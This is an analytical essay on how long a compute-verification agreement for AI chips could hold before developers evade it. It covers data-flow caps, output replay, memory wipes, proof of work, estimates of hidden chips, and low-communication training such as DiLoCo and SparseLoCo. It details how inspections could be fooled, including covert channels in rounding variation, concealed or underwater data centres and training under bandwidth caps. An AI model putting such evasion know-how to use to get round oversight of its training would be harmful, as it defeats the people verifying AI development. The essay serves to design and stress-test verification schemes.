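# How long a compute-verification agreement can hold before evasion methods are developed

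## What the agreement checks and why the checks may stop working

In a compute-verification agreement, companies or states accept limits on how they use their AI chips and let an outside party check that they comply. "Compute" means computing capacity. One proposal would let data centres keep running existing AI models but forbid them to train new ones. The motive, according to Joshua Clymer in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, is that powerful AI may at some point frighten companies or governments enough that they want to slow it down and buy time for safety work and oversight.

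Chips are convenient to check. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by a United Nations scientific advisory board, gives several reasons, including that inspectors can measure computing capacity and that only a few companies own enough of it to matter.

The quickest checks detect training only indirectly, and most look for the heavy data traffic that training now causes between machines. Training methods change, and a developer who learned to train with very little traffic might pass every inspection. How long a check stays effective therefore depends on how long it would take someone to invent such a method and put it to use.

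### Training, inference and the traffic between machines

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights. The computer runs a passage of text through the model, compares the model's prediction of each next word with the actual word, and calculates a gradient, which gives the change needed in each weight. It then adjusts the weights slightly and repeats the process many thousands of times. The developer occasionally saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. During inference, the finished model answers users' questions, and its weights do not change.

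No single machine could train a leading model in a reasonable time, so developers run many copies of the model side by side, each on different text. After every step, the copies have to pool their gradients, or they would become different models. A gradient has one number for every weight, so each exchange is roughly as large as the model itself. Copies that are only answering questions don't need to exchange anything with each other. They only receive and send text, which takes a few bytes per word.

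In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) estimate how much more network traffic training needs than inference. For training, they use the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. Its gradient takes up about 1.34 terabytes, and each group of machines holding a copy of the model has to send and receive that much at every step. If a step lasts ten seconds, the traffic averages about 260 gigabytes per second. For inference, they assume 10,000 tokens (word fragments) per second on each chip, two bytes per token and a group of 72 chips, which comes to about 1.4 megabytes per second. Those figures imply that training needs nearly 200,000 times as much traffic. They found a similar ratio in a small experiment, with about 1 gigabyte per second between two machines during training and 10 kilobytes per second during inference. The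 experiment used only four chips and small models, so conditions were very different from those in a commercial data centre, but the gap would still be large even if these estimates were well off.

Training by reinforcement learning can be hard to distinguish from serving customers. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the recorded attempts, called rollouts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Producing rollouts is inference, which Clymer points out is a large share of the work; only the adjustment afterwards needs gradients. A data centre generating rollouts for a forbidden model may therefore look much like one answering customers when checked at the cables. Ord (2025) draws the same distinction for policy in general in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, noting that a company's growing inference capacity may serve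 outside users or be part of a more complex training programme within the lab.

### The agreement and its parties

The verifier checks whether the developer, the company or state whose computing is under inspection, keeps to the agreement. Technical papers call the developer the prover. If the agreement allows only inference, the verifier wants confidence that the data centre runs only whitelisted models (those approved in advance) and that no unreported training takes place there, even inside a single server or rack. A rack is a cabinet of tightly connected chips, and most of the proposed checks apply to it as a unit. Both claims the verifier wants confidence in come from a list in *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*.

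These claims concern declared compute, the chips that the developer has reported. The developer may also own hidden compute, which the verifier does not know about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), which proposes recording all the traffic of a declared cluster, leaves undeclared chips out of scope. A verifier cannot monitor chips it has not found, so it needs other methods to find them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers several, including satellite images, inspections of suspect sites, suppliers' records and whistleblowers.

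In the hardest case, the two parties are rival states. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya (2026) assumes that each party consists of a government colluding with all of its domestic companies. The developer wants to cheat undetected, and the verifier may want to use the inspections to steal model weights, code and training data. Neither can trust what the other says a device does, and inspecting the device isn't enough, because nobody can reliably prove that an advanced chip contains no sabotage. Cankaya therefore has each party distrust any foreign-made processor, even after inspecting it, and any foreign software whose correctness it cannot prove mathematically. This is why Clymer restricts himself to hardware-enforced measures that require no trust in chips already installed.

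Cankaya does make one assumption in the verifier's favour, which is that a state that has signed such an agreement would want to keep any cheating secret. Cryptographers call such an opponent a covert adversary. Random sampling needs to catch it only once. This advantage is limited, because a cheating state can build a replica of the verification equipment and practise on it in private until a method works reliably. A failed check also doesn't identify its cause, so if faults and software errors produce mismatches every week, a state caught once can blame a fault.

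Checking the agreement would be much simpler if it required the chips to be switched off. The research note *notes on software based compute usage verification* describes how inspectors could visit the large data centres and see whether they are using a huge amount of power and cooling. But everyone would lose the use of the models they already have, including assistants that people are attached to and that have economic value. If the chips are allowed to run, an electricity meter is far less help. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), a verifier stops making progress if it has a meter, the developer's declarations and the ability to rerun declared work, but no sensors on site. The parties could still fall back on switching the chips off if the subtler checks fail.

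The same note raises an objection to the whole approach, which is that the chips could instead go in a data centre in Greenland, where an American and a Chinese technician would set up each one together. That may well be better for a modest number of chips. But it would mean moving the hardware, and on Cankaya's assumptions at least one of the technicians would be setting up a foreign chip that his government does not trust.

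### From checking training to allowing only inference

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early and detailed scheme for policing AI development through chips. The scheme would leave training legal but verify which training runs had taken place and whether they followed agreed rules. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. The developer would keep a transcript of every training run, with its data, settings and intermediate checkpoints, and the two parties would jointly confirm that retraining from the transcript led to the snapshots. Governments would also track chips through the supply chain so that nobody could stockpile unreported ones.

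Shavit acknowledged that the scheme depended on the most advanced models continuing to need very large training runs, and that many of the hundreds of thousands of chips already sold lacked the security features it required. He also noted that anyone could copy a finished model and run it on ordinary graphics cards, because inference needs far less bandwidth between chips than training does. Shavit saw this as a gap in coverage, but the later proposals make use of it, since an agreement can limit the bandwidth between chips to what inference needs.

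Sarbakysh and Moskvin trace that idea to Kulp and colleagues, who in 2024 described a "fixed set" of chips, tightly wired to one another and hard to connect to any others. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considered a broader control, under which chips would run only models approved by an international authority. This would require that authority to have technical control over nearly all the world's AI chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) gave a more optimistic timeline, concluding that states could verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, using purpose-built monitoring hardware and a special data centre that both sides had verified.

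The most recent proposals aim to be quicker to install. Clymer, writing between late 2025 and the spring of 2026, asked what governments could securely install with one year of lead time. Cankaya wants equipment that can be fitted to existing data centres in weeks or months. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in 2026 as a recommendation, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040. The plan includes checks of this kind.

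Equipment installed in a data centre within months cannot rely on redesigned chips, so it has to work from what is visible outside them. Some of that depends on how models happen to be trained today. Clymer accepts this limitation and thinks the quick measures need to hold only until governments have built sturdier security into the chips themselves.

### Four measures

Data-flow limits cap how much data may enter and leave a rack. The crudest version is to replace the fast cables between racks, which Clymer says carry around 400 gigabytes per second, with ordinary connections that carry about 100 megabytes per second. Simple devices on the cables could then limit each rack to about 100 kilobytes per second, which he calculates is still enough for text. The verifier measures the volume of traffic without reading it, so the developer reveals few secrets.

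Output recomputation, also called replay, checks whether a developer's servers are running the model it declared. Network taps, devices that copy passing traffic, record the servers' inputs and outputs, and the verifier has a random sample of requests rerun. An answer that the declared model would not have given is a sign that something else was running. However, the same model with the same input does not always give exactly the same output, because chips round numbers in slightly different ways. A developer could hide data in these variations, creating a covert channel, which is a way to send undeclared information inside traffic that appears legitimate. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) offers a remedy. If the developer also reports certain details of how the chips did the calculation, a rerun can predict the outputs exactly across several generations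 of Nvidia hardware, so any output that differs from the prediction fails the check.

Memory wipes are meant to erase the changed weights that covert training must store between steps. The verifier makes the server fill its memory with random-looking data, then demands pieces of that data at short notice. A server that had kept something else in that space could not regenerate the missing pieces in time. The approved model is then reloaded from the whitelist. Each wipe destroys any forbidden checkpoint that the server had built up or was still receiving.

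Proof of work and proof of memory compare the resources used by declared tasks with the capacity of the servers. The verifier reruns some of the tasks, measures how much chip time or memory they use, and estimates the total for all of them. If that total is close to the servers' capacity, the developer has little left for anything else. These checks use customers' own requests as evidence. In Bitcoin, proof of work is instead the answer to a puzzle that takes a lot of computation to solve but little to check. The answer shows only that someone did the computation, and has no other use. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) adapts puzzles of the Bitcoin kind to AI chips, to test whether the chips' timing and memory behaviour reveals how busy they are.

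Clymer thinks all of these measures amount to restricting communication between servers, and he sees no reason in principle why training must always need more communication than inference. If he is right, none of them is permanent. But his description fits proof of work less well than the others, because proof of work takes away spare capacity, and a training method that sends very little data still needs hardware to run on.

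### Holding time

A measure's holding time runs from the day it takes effect until a developer can train covertly at useful efficiency despite it. "Useful" means noticeably better than the developer could manage with its hidden chips alone, since otherwise the developer has no reason to take the risk.

Someone may conceive a method of evasion well before anyone makes it work at the scale of a leading model, and it may take longer still before a developer can use it without the verifier noticing. The history of DiLoCo shows how far apart these events can be. DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, is a form of low-communication training, in which separate groups of chips exchange far less data than usual. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried a basic version in 2026, it cut the traffic between their two machines about a hundredfold and the training still made progress, but the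 remaining bursts set off an alert at 1 megabyte per second. For that version and that alert, an analyst who had dated the failure of data-flow limits from the 2023 paper would have been more than two years early.

The opposite mistake is to assume that research begins on the day the agreement does. The proposed measures are public, and a developer that expects them can start looking for ways round them during the negotiations. A rough formula keeps the parts separate:

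holding time = time to conceive a method + time to make it work at scale + time to learn to use it undetected − head start

If the three stages take 10, 8 and 6 months and the head start is 9 months (all invented figures), the measure holds for 15 months. If the head start is longer than the three stages together, the measure never holds. The stages can overlap, which shortens the total. Outsiders can often see the first event, because researchers publish, and can sometimes see the second. The verifier by definition fails to see the third, so an analyst has to estimate its date from the other two and from the measure's known weak points.

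Clymer's own figure, for stricter versions of these measures and without rapid AI-driven research, is a guess of at least a year. To get an estimate that others can examine and dispute, the analyst can proceed as follows:

1. Estimate how much hidden compute the developer may have and what it could achieve unaided. This sets the target, because a measure that slows declared chips far below that level adds little further protection.
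2. For each measure, compare what an evader would need with the best that published methods can do. The difference is what somebody still has to invent, and it may be a factor of ten in one case and ten thousand in another.
3. Look at how long comparable technical limits lasted once capable people had a reason to defeat them.
4. Convert the missing research into months, as a range, allowing for the head start and for AI systems that speed up research.
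5. Set the length of the agreement by the early end of that range, and decide in advance which measure will replace which.

The estimate of how long the agreement can hold needs redoing whenever one of its inputs changes. A new paper on low-communication training or the discovery of a hidden data centre can suddenly shorten it.

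## How much hidden chips could do on their own

Checks on declared chips do not slow training on chips the verifier has not found. The amount of hidden compute therefore limits what any verification agreement can achieve, and an analyst needs a rough estimate of it before judging any of the agreement's measures.

Suppose that a developer hides a share h of its chips, and that the checks make training on the rest s times less efficient. If the two groups of chips work on separate jobs, the developer keeps this fraction of its original training capacity:

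remaining capacity = h + (1 − h) / s

Stricter checks raise s, which reduces how much the declared chips contribute, but they don't change h. The declared and hidden chips contribute equally when s equals the ratio of declared to hidden compute, which is 19 if the developer hides 5% of its chips and 999 if it hides 0.1%. At higher values of s, most of the forbidden training happens on hidden chips, and slowing the declared ones further gains little.

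| Slowdown on declared chips (s) | Capacity left if 5% is hidden (own arithmetic) | Capacity left if 0.1% is hidden (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no checks) | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 9.8% | 5.1% |
| 100 | 6.0% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 5.0% | 0.1% |

If 5% of the chips are hidden, raising the slowdown on the rest from 20-fold to 1,000-fold roughly halves what the developer can still do. If only 0.1% are hidden, the same increase cuts it by a factor of about 25. Very strict checks are therefore worthwhile only if the verifier also finds nearly all the chips.

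The formula may overstate the verifier's advantage, because a developer may get more out of its hidden and declared chips than the formula predicts if it uses them together on one training run, as the next section describes.

### Estimates of the hidden share

In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Clymer assumes that a developer might conceal about 5% of its compute. He doubts that outsiders could tell whether the Chinese government had moved 5% of China's chips into secret data centres. He cites intelligence agencies' past counts of concealed weapons, such as tanks and warheads, which had a median error of 15%. He expects chips to be easier to count than missiles.

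He gives no source for the 15%. Even if it is right, half of the counts were off by more than that, and a verifier would have to be three times as accurate as the typical agency to rule out a hidden 5%. Some counts have been much worse. The Federation of American Scientists' *DIA Estimates For Chinese Nuclear Warheads* (2019) describes US Defense Intelligence Agency estimates of China's stockpile that were consistently higher than those of other American agencies, sometimes extraordinarily so. This is only one case, and an overcount doesn't itself hide anything, but an agency that unsure of the total could not notice that 5% was missing.

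The AI Futures Project made a separate estimate for the plan in its *AI 2040* scenario, with an 80% interval of 0.1% to 1.4% for the share of the world's AI compute that China could hide by the start of the deal. The estimate assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal starts and does so competently, that the United States carries out the plan's countermeasures competently, and that the Americans never get unambiguous evidence of a violation. A longer head start or a careless American effort would raise the figures. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029 (an H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip), so the interval corresponds to between 200,000 and 2.8 million of them.

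Clymer's 5% is a share of one developer's or one country's compute, while the AI Futures Project gives a share of the world's. To convert between them, we need China's share of the world's compute, which we can roughly estimate from Epoch AI's study of chip smuggling, *Diversion and resale* (2026). Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's. This implies that China had about 9% of the world total. Given the study's 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million smuggled H100-equivalents, the share could have been between about 7% and 13%.

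If China has 9% of the world's compute, Clymer's 5% of China's compute is about 0.45% of the world's, which is inside the AI Futures Project's interval. That interval, 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's compute, is about 1% to 16% of China's. If China hid 0.1% of the world's compute, the checks on its declared chips would reach the point of diminishing returns at a slowdown of about 90, or about 5 if it hid 1.4%. A target of 1,000 makes sense only for a developer that hides 0.1% of its own compute. These figures use shares from the end of 2025, so an analyst should redo them with the shares at the time of signing.

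The smuggling estimate also shows how imprecise the starting count is. Epoch AI's interval spans 1.3 million H100-equivalents, whereas 5% of China's compute in 2025 was about 100,000. The interval is so wide mainly because nobody knows what proportion of smuggling is detected. The study assumes a detection rate of 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Inspectors with access to sales records should do better than outsiders working from indictments and news reports, but they would have to do much better to reliably detect a diversion of 100,000 H100-equivalents.

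Records of who bought the chips are a good starting point for estimating how many could be hidden. In the data used by Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) in *How to Catch a GPU*, 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips have a known corporate owner, and another 1.12 million belong to unspecified owners in China. They think most of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, or about 5% of the total. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, though nothing suggests that a single government has all of these chips.

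Knowing who owns hidden chips doesn't show which building they are in. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably pick out data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, because their cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the kind of chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Clymer built an image classifier that found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. That study is too small to establish the limit precisely, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect more than the classifier did.

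These limits apply to owners who aren't trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger size would be difficult. Power is one obstacle. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, but it also notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce as much, so a state might generate the electricity in secret. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds it technically feasible to run 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed, though only under demanding conditions. The best chance of catching such a project would be during construction, by watching the few firms that make suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables.

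A hidden share of around 5% of a large country's compute is therefore a reasonable working assumption. An analyst who prefers a figure well below 1% should be able to name the records and inspections that would justify it.

### How better algorithms strengthen hidden chips

Hidden chips become more useful over time, even if their number stays fixed, because researchers keep finding ways to reach a given level of capability with less computation. If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, one hidden chip can do after a year what would have taken g chips at the start, and after two years what would have taken g². Checks on declared chips don't prevent this, even if they work perfectly.

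The time it takes to make up for a small number of chips follows directly. Let C be the computing capacity behind the most advanced models when the agreement begins, so that the hidden chips amount to h × C. After t years they are worth h × gᵗ × C. They match the original capacity when h × gᵗ = 1, and taking logarithms gives

t = ln(1/h) / ln(g)

With 5% hidden and efficiency tripling each year, t is ln(20) / ln(3), or about 2.7 years.

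| Hidden share (h) | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 16 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.1 years | 0.7 years |
| 1.4% | 3.9 years | 2.4 years | 1.5 years | 1.0 year |
| 0.1% | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 2.5 years | 1.7 years |

*Years until hidden chips match the starting frontier (own arithmetic).*

The hidden share and the rate both affect the result, but the rate has a larger effect than one might expect. Finding enough hidden chips to cut the share fiftyfold, from 5% to 0.1%, adds 3.6 years at the slowest rate in the table and one year at the fastest.

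The share h must be a share of the compute held by whoever trained the frontier models, not of the world total, because no single company uses all the world's compute. Epoch AI notes that xAI, a leading American AI company, had about 660,000 H100-equivalents in 2025, or 3% of the world total. A hidden project with 1.4% of the world's compute would have had nearly half as much as xAI. At a rate of 3, it would have caught up in about eight months instead of the 3.9 years in the table.

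The result, t, is the time needed to match the starting frontier, but dangerous AI may require more computation than that. If it requires ten times as much, the project needs another 2.1 years at a rate of 3, or ten months at 16. However, a developer that already has a frontier model can secretly continue training it from the first day. For that developer, t is better understood as the date when the hidden chips can train as fast as the whole fleet once did, with slow progress before then.

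*AI 2040* assumes a much longer delay. *Introducing Plan A*, a summary of the scenario on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the hidden share at 1.5% of chips and reports the AI Futures Project's calculation that those chips would take more than a decade to give their owner a decisive advantage. That is a more distant goal than matching the starting frontier. The plan also deliberately slows algorithmic progress and relies mainly on adding monitored chips to improve AI, which a hidden project cannot copy. The length of the delay depends heavily on that policy. By the formula, a project with 1.5% of the starting capacity would need ten years just to match the starting frontier only if efficiency improved by no more than about 1.5 times a year.

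### Why published rates differ

The rate of 3 in the table comes from Ho and colleagues, who analysed hundreds of past language models in 2024. They found an improvement of 2.83 times a year, or about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. The rate of 6 comes from Epoch AI, and the range of 16 to 60 comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Rates can differ this much without any being mistaken because they can measure different things, so it is important to check what a rate measures before using it.

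Some estimates cover only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, but later stages can add a great deal. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was worth a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. If that happened in one year alongside the usual tripling, the combined gain for that year would be thirtyfold, though it would be wrong to assume the same for every year after. Reasoning models also need more compute to run, which matters to a project with few chips.

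Estimates also disagree for a statistical reason. Companies with better algorithms have tended to use more compute as well, so the two effects are hard to separate in historical data. Gundlach and colleagues mention an argument that correcting for this would cut Ho's total by about a factor of ten. Their own reconstruction of the same period gives a total gain of 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year. At that rate, a hidden 5% would need four years to match the starting frontier, and a hidden 0.1% would need more than nine.

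The choice of baseline can completely change the measured rate of efficiency gains. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large models of one modern design. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to the kind of network used before 2017, but stays at twice that of ordinary modern models. A hidden project would start with today's methods, so the analyst needs a rate measured against them, but most historical figures use an older baseline.

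Every published rate also comes from a period when companies could experiment freely. Gundlach and colleagues note that the computation used for notable models grew about fourfold each year, and suggest this growth may explain most of the measured progress, more than the passage of time does. An agreement that restricted large experiments might therefore lower g. Limits on research itself might lower it further, though AI systems that do research might raise it. A later section on converting research into months covers both of these effects.

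### Gains that appear only at large scale

Readers of *AI 2040* disagreed about how much small projects benefit from better algorithms. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader attributed about 90% of algorithmic progress to improvements that depend on scale, and so thought a small laboratory was unlikely to reach superintelligence without a huge amount of compute. Another expected researchers to publish an algorithm efficient enough for superhuman AI on modest hardware, after which limits on large data centres would no longer help.

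The main evidence for the first view comes from Gundlach and colleagues. They trained small models, with at most 29 million weights, and removed recent improvements to see how much computation each had saved. Most had saved less than half. They then compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. Extending this trend to the training budgets of 2023 gave the transformer an advantage of several hundred times.

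Dividing computation better between larger models and more text also helped large projects most. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the reconstructed gains on a logarithmic scale. At small scale, all the improvements between 2012 and 2023 combined produced a less than hundredfold gain.

The hundredfold gain over eleven years at small scale doesn't apply to hidden projects, because "small" in this study means roughly 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations. Assuming that an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second and that training uses 40% of this, a single chip performs 10¹⁶ in under a minute. A hidden cluster of 100,000 would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ in a hundred days, more than 20,000 times the 2023 budget at which the study finds very large gains. Even 1,000 hidden chips would comfortably exceed that budget. If the small-scale gain did apply, it would help a verifier greatly, because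 it amounts to about 1.5 times a year, and at that rate a hidden 5% would need more than seven years to match the starting frontier.

A hidden project worth worrying about is thus large by the standards of this research. It would miss part of any new improvement that helps only at the very largest scale, but far less than someone with a handful of chips would. The experiments also leave a lot open, because the trend extends a factor of about a million beyond the models that Gundlach and colleagues trained, and they didn't test reinforcement learning or anything invented after 2023.

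Scale could still help the verifier by making improvements harder to discover. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an improvement of this kind may look unimpressive in a small test, so a developer might need a large one to recognise it. A hidden project would have to use scarce chips to find out what works before it could benefit. Rates below 3 are therefore worth considering for an agreement that also prevents large experiments on declared chips. The case for assuming them is weak, though, because the project could also use research published elsewhere, and past experience doesn't rule out an invention that works well on few chips.

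### Training thresholds that can change

A fixed limit on the size of training runs allows more capable models every year as algorithms improve. To account for this, MIRI's draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), makes its limits adjustable. The draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The parties could change both thresholds during the negotiations or after the agreement took effect.

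The upper limit is low by current standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would already cover a training run of that size. They chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how large a dangerous training run would have to be. They also expect models trained at the limit to be more capable by the time an agreement starts. To slow this improvement, the draft also restricts research into better algorithms.

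To keep the permitted capability constant, the parties would have to divide the upper threshold by g every year. It would fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² in a little over four years if g is 3, and in about 20 months if g is 16. At that point, the range in which training is legal but monitored would have disappeared, unless the parties had also reduced the lower threshold.

The draft also forbids anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Under the same assumptions about chip speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so the chip limit is initially low enough to support the training limit. But they would need only about 18 days to perform 10²². If the parties lowered the training limit, they would have to lower the chip limit too, which would bring more small owners under the rules.

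Lowering the threshold is straightforward for declared chips, but it does not help anyone find a hidden cluster. If the computation needed for a given training run falls threefold each year, a run that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents when the agreement begins will need only 10,000 about two years later. If it falls sixteenfold each year, that will take ten months. Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to stop reliably detecting clusters at roughly that size. They conclude that as the computation needed for a violation falls, the search for hidden chips will fail before either the tracking of new chips or the monitoring of declared ones.

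## Limits on the data that leaves and enters a server rack

Data-flow limits apply to whole racks of roughly 100 H100-equivalents each, because the dense copper wiring inside a rack is hard to meter. Clymer considers whether governments could securely install each of five measures with a year's notice. He answers yes without qualification only for the two that limit data flow: removing the fast cables and capping the speed of the remaining ones.

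Removing the fast cables may not be enough, because the ordinary network that data centres use for requests and answers can also be fast enough to carry gradients. The remaining connection therefore needs a cap. The proposals compared below would cap each rack separately. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes a looser alternative, an adjustable limit on the number of connected chips or on their total bandwidth.

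A cap does not restrict training inside a single rack. Under the chip-speed assumptions used above for hidden clusters, a rack of 100 H100s could train a model with 7 billion weights on 140 billion tokens in under two days (own arithmetic). Clymer points out that a developer might run thousands of small experiments side by side and send out only the results. This could help it find better algorithms to use on its hidden chips. His example, in which every rack trains a GPT-3-sized model every few hours, seems much too fast. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations, which would take the same rack about three months.

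### Caps of 100 KB/s and 10 MB/s

Clymer bases the tighter of the two proposed caps, 100 KB/s per rack, on Google's traffic. In late 2025 Google had about 3 million H100-equivalents and processed 480 trillion tokens a month. At 100 H100-equivalents per rack, that is 30,000 racks, each handling 16 billion tokens a month, or about 6,200 tokens per second (own arithmetic). Clymer's text gives 12 billion tokens per rack per second, which must be a slip, because it would mean tens of gigabytes of text every second. His final figure of 20 KB/s is about right, since 6,200 tokens at three or four bytes each come to between 19 and 25 KB/s. The cap would then be about five times the average traffic per rack.

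The true margin is probably smaller, because the calculation spreads Google's tokens over all its chips, including those that were training models or idle. If only a fifth of the chips were serving text, their racks would average about 100 KB/s, leaving no room under the cap for busy hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate 1.4 MB/s for a rack working at full speed, which is 14 times the cap. A developer could comply by spreading its customers over more racks, but each rack would then do less useful work.

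The looser cap of 10 MB/s would avoid this problem, since it is seven times Sarbakysh and Moskvin's figure, but it would also let through a hundred times more training data than the tighter cap. The table shows how long a rack would need to send one gradient for a model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight.

| Connection | Speed | Time to send 1 terabyte (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
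| Fast cables between racks | 400 GB/s | 2.5 seconds |
| Ordinary replacement cables | 100 MB/s | 2.8 hours |
| Looser cap | 10 MB/s | 28 hours |
| Tighter cap | 100 KB/s | 116 days |

Either cap would make ordinary training impractically slow. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long it would take to train DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, over home internet connections that upload at 60 megabits per second (7.5 MB/s, slightly below the looser cap). Each of the 235,000 updates would take about eight days, and the whole run would take about 5,000 years.

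A developer could reduce traffic by processing more text at each step and taking fewer steps. Clymer estimates that this would cut traffic less than tenfold, because beyond a certain amount of text per step, a model still needs thousands of sequential steps. To train under a cap, a developer needs low-communication training.

### Merging less often

DiLoCo is the best-known method of this kind. Each group of chips has its own copy of the model, called a replica, and trains it for many steps on its own share of the text. At the end of the round, the system calculates how far each replica's weights have moved and averages the results:

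shared update = average over all replicas of (weights at start of round − weights at end of round)

It treats this average as if it were a gradient and uses it to adjust a shared model, from which all the replicas start the next round. If a round lasts 100 steps, the replicas exchange data a hundredth as often. However, the replicas diverge during the round, and the average of two good models can be worse than either. According to Epoch AI, rounds of up to 500 steps reduced performance only slightly in the original work.

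Google researchers have since improved the method. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, sends one part of the model at a time while training continues. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version, in which the replicas no longer wait for one another. With eight replicas and models of up to 9 billion weights, this version matched ordinary training with about a hundredth of the bandwidth. A model with 5 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, averaged 69.8 on text tests, compared with 70.1 for its conventionally trained counterpart.

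The drop in model quality depends on the model's size and the number of replicas. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) measured this drop in models with 35 million to 10 billion weights, merging the replicas every 30 steps. They compared the models' loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text.

| Weights in the model | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
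|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |

*Change in loss compared with ordinary training, from Charles and colleagues; lower is better.*

Splitting training across replicas raises the loss less for larger models, which favours a frontier developer, but the loss rises as replicas are added. Even small increases matter, because making up for a 1.1% higher loss takes about 25% more computation on the trend that Charles and colleagues fitted to ordinary training (own arithmetic). Epoch AI reads the same experiments less favourably, and equates going from one replica to eight with dividing the training compute by 1.5. If that trend continued, training with 10,000 replicas would need six times as much computation as ordinary training, though no published run has used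 anywhere near that many.

Merging less often would not by itself bring a frontier model's traffic under either cap. Charles and colleagues simulated training a model with 405 billion weights whose replicas merge every 300 steps. Even if the chips spent half their time waiting, each replica would need about 0.7 gigabits per second, nearly nine times the looser cap and 900 times the tighter one.

### Sending smaller updates

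Compression is the other way to reduce the data sent. SparseLoCo, which *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) introduced, sends only the largest 1% to 3% of the numbers in each update and rounds each to two bits. The sender keeps a record of what it left out and adds it to the next update, so the information is delayed rather than lost. In tests on models of up to 2 billion weights, SparseLoCo achieved a lower loss than DiLoCo with uncompressed updates.

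Clymer thinks compression could in principle go much further. A gradient contains no information beyond the model and the text that produced it, and the text may be a million times smaller than the gradient. But a developer who sent the text instead would have to repeat the computation at every destination, and would gain nothing from having many racks. Compression helps the developer only if the short version also takes little computation to unpack, and nobody has shown that this is possible at anything close to millionfold compression.

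A third approach is to train parts of a model separately. A part that is learning one programming tool needs few updates from a part that is learning game design, so the two can train for much longer without communicating. Clymer cites work in which specialist models trained for about 10,000 H100-hours each before they were merged. A rack of 100 chips could complete that training in about four days. However, models benefit from learning many subjects together, and it is unclear how much a frontier model would lose if its parts rarely exchanged updates.

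### The largest runs so far

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) give the strongest evidence that these savings work together at a substantial size. They trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using volunteers' machines and the public internet. Up to 20 replicas took part at a time, each on at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. The researchers used SparseLoCo, merging every 30 steps and compressing each update 146-fold. In each round, the machines computed for 20 minutes and exchanged data for 70 seconds, so they were training about 94.5% of the time.

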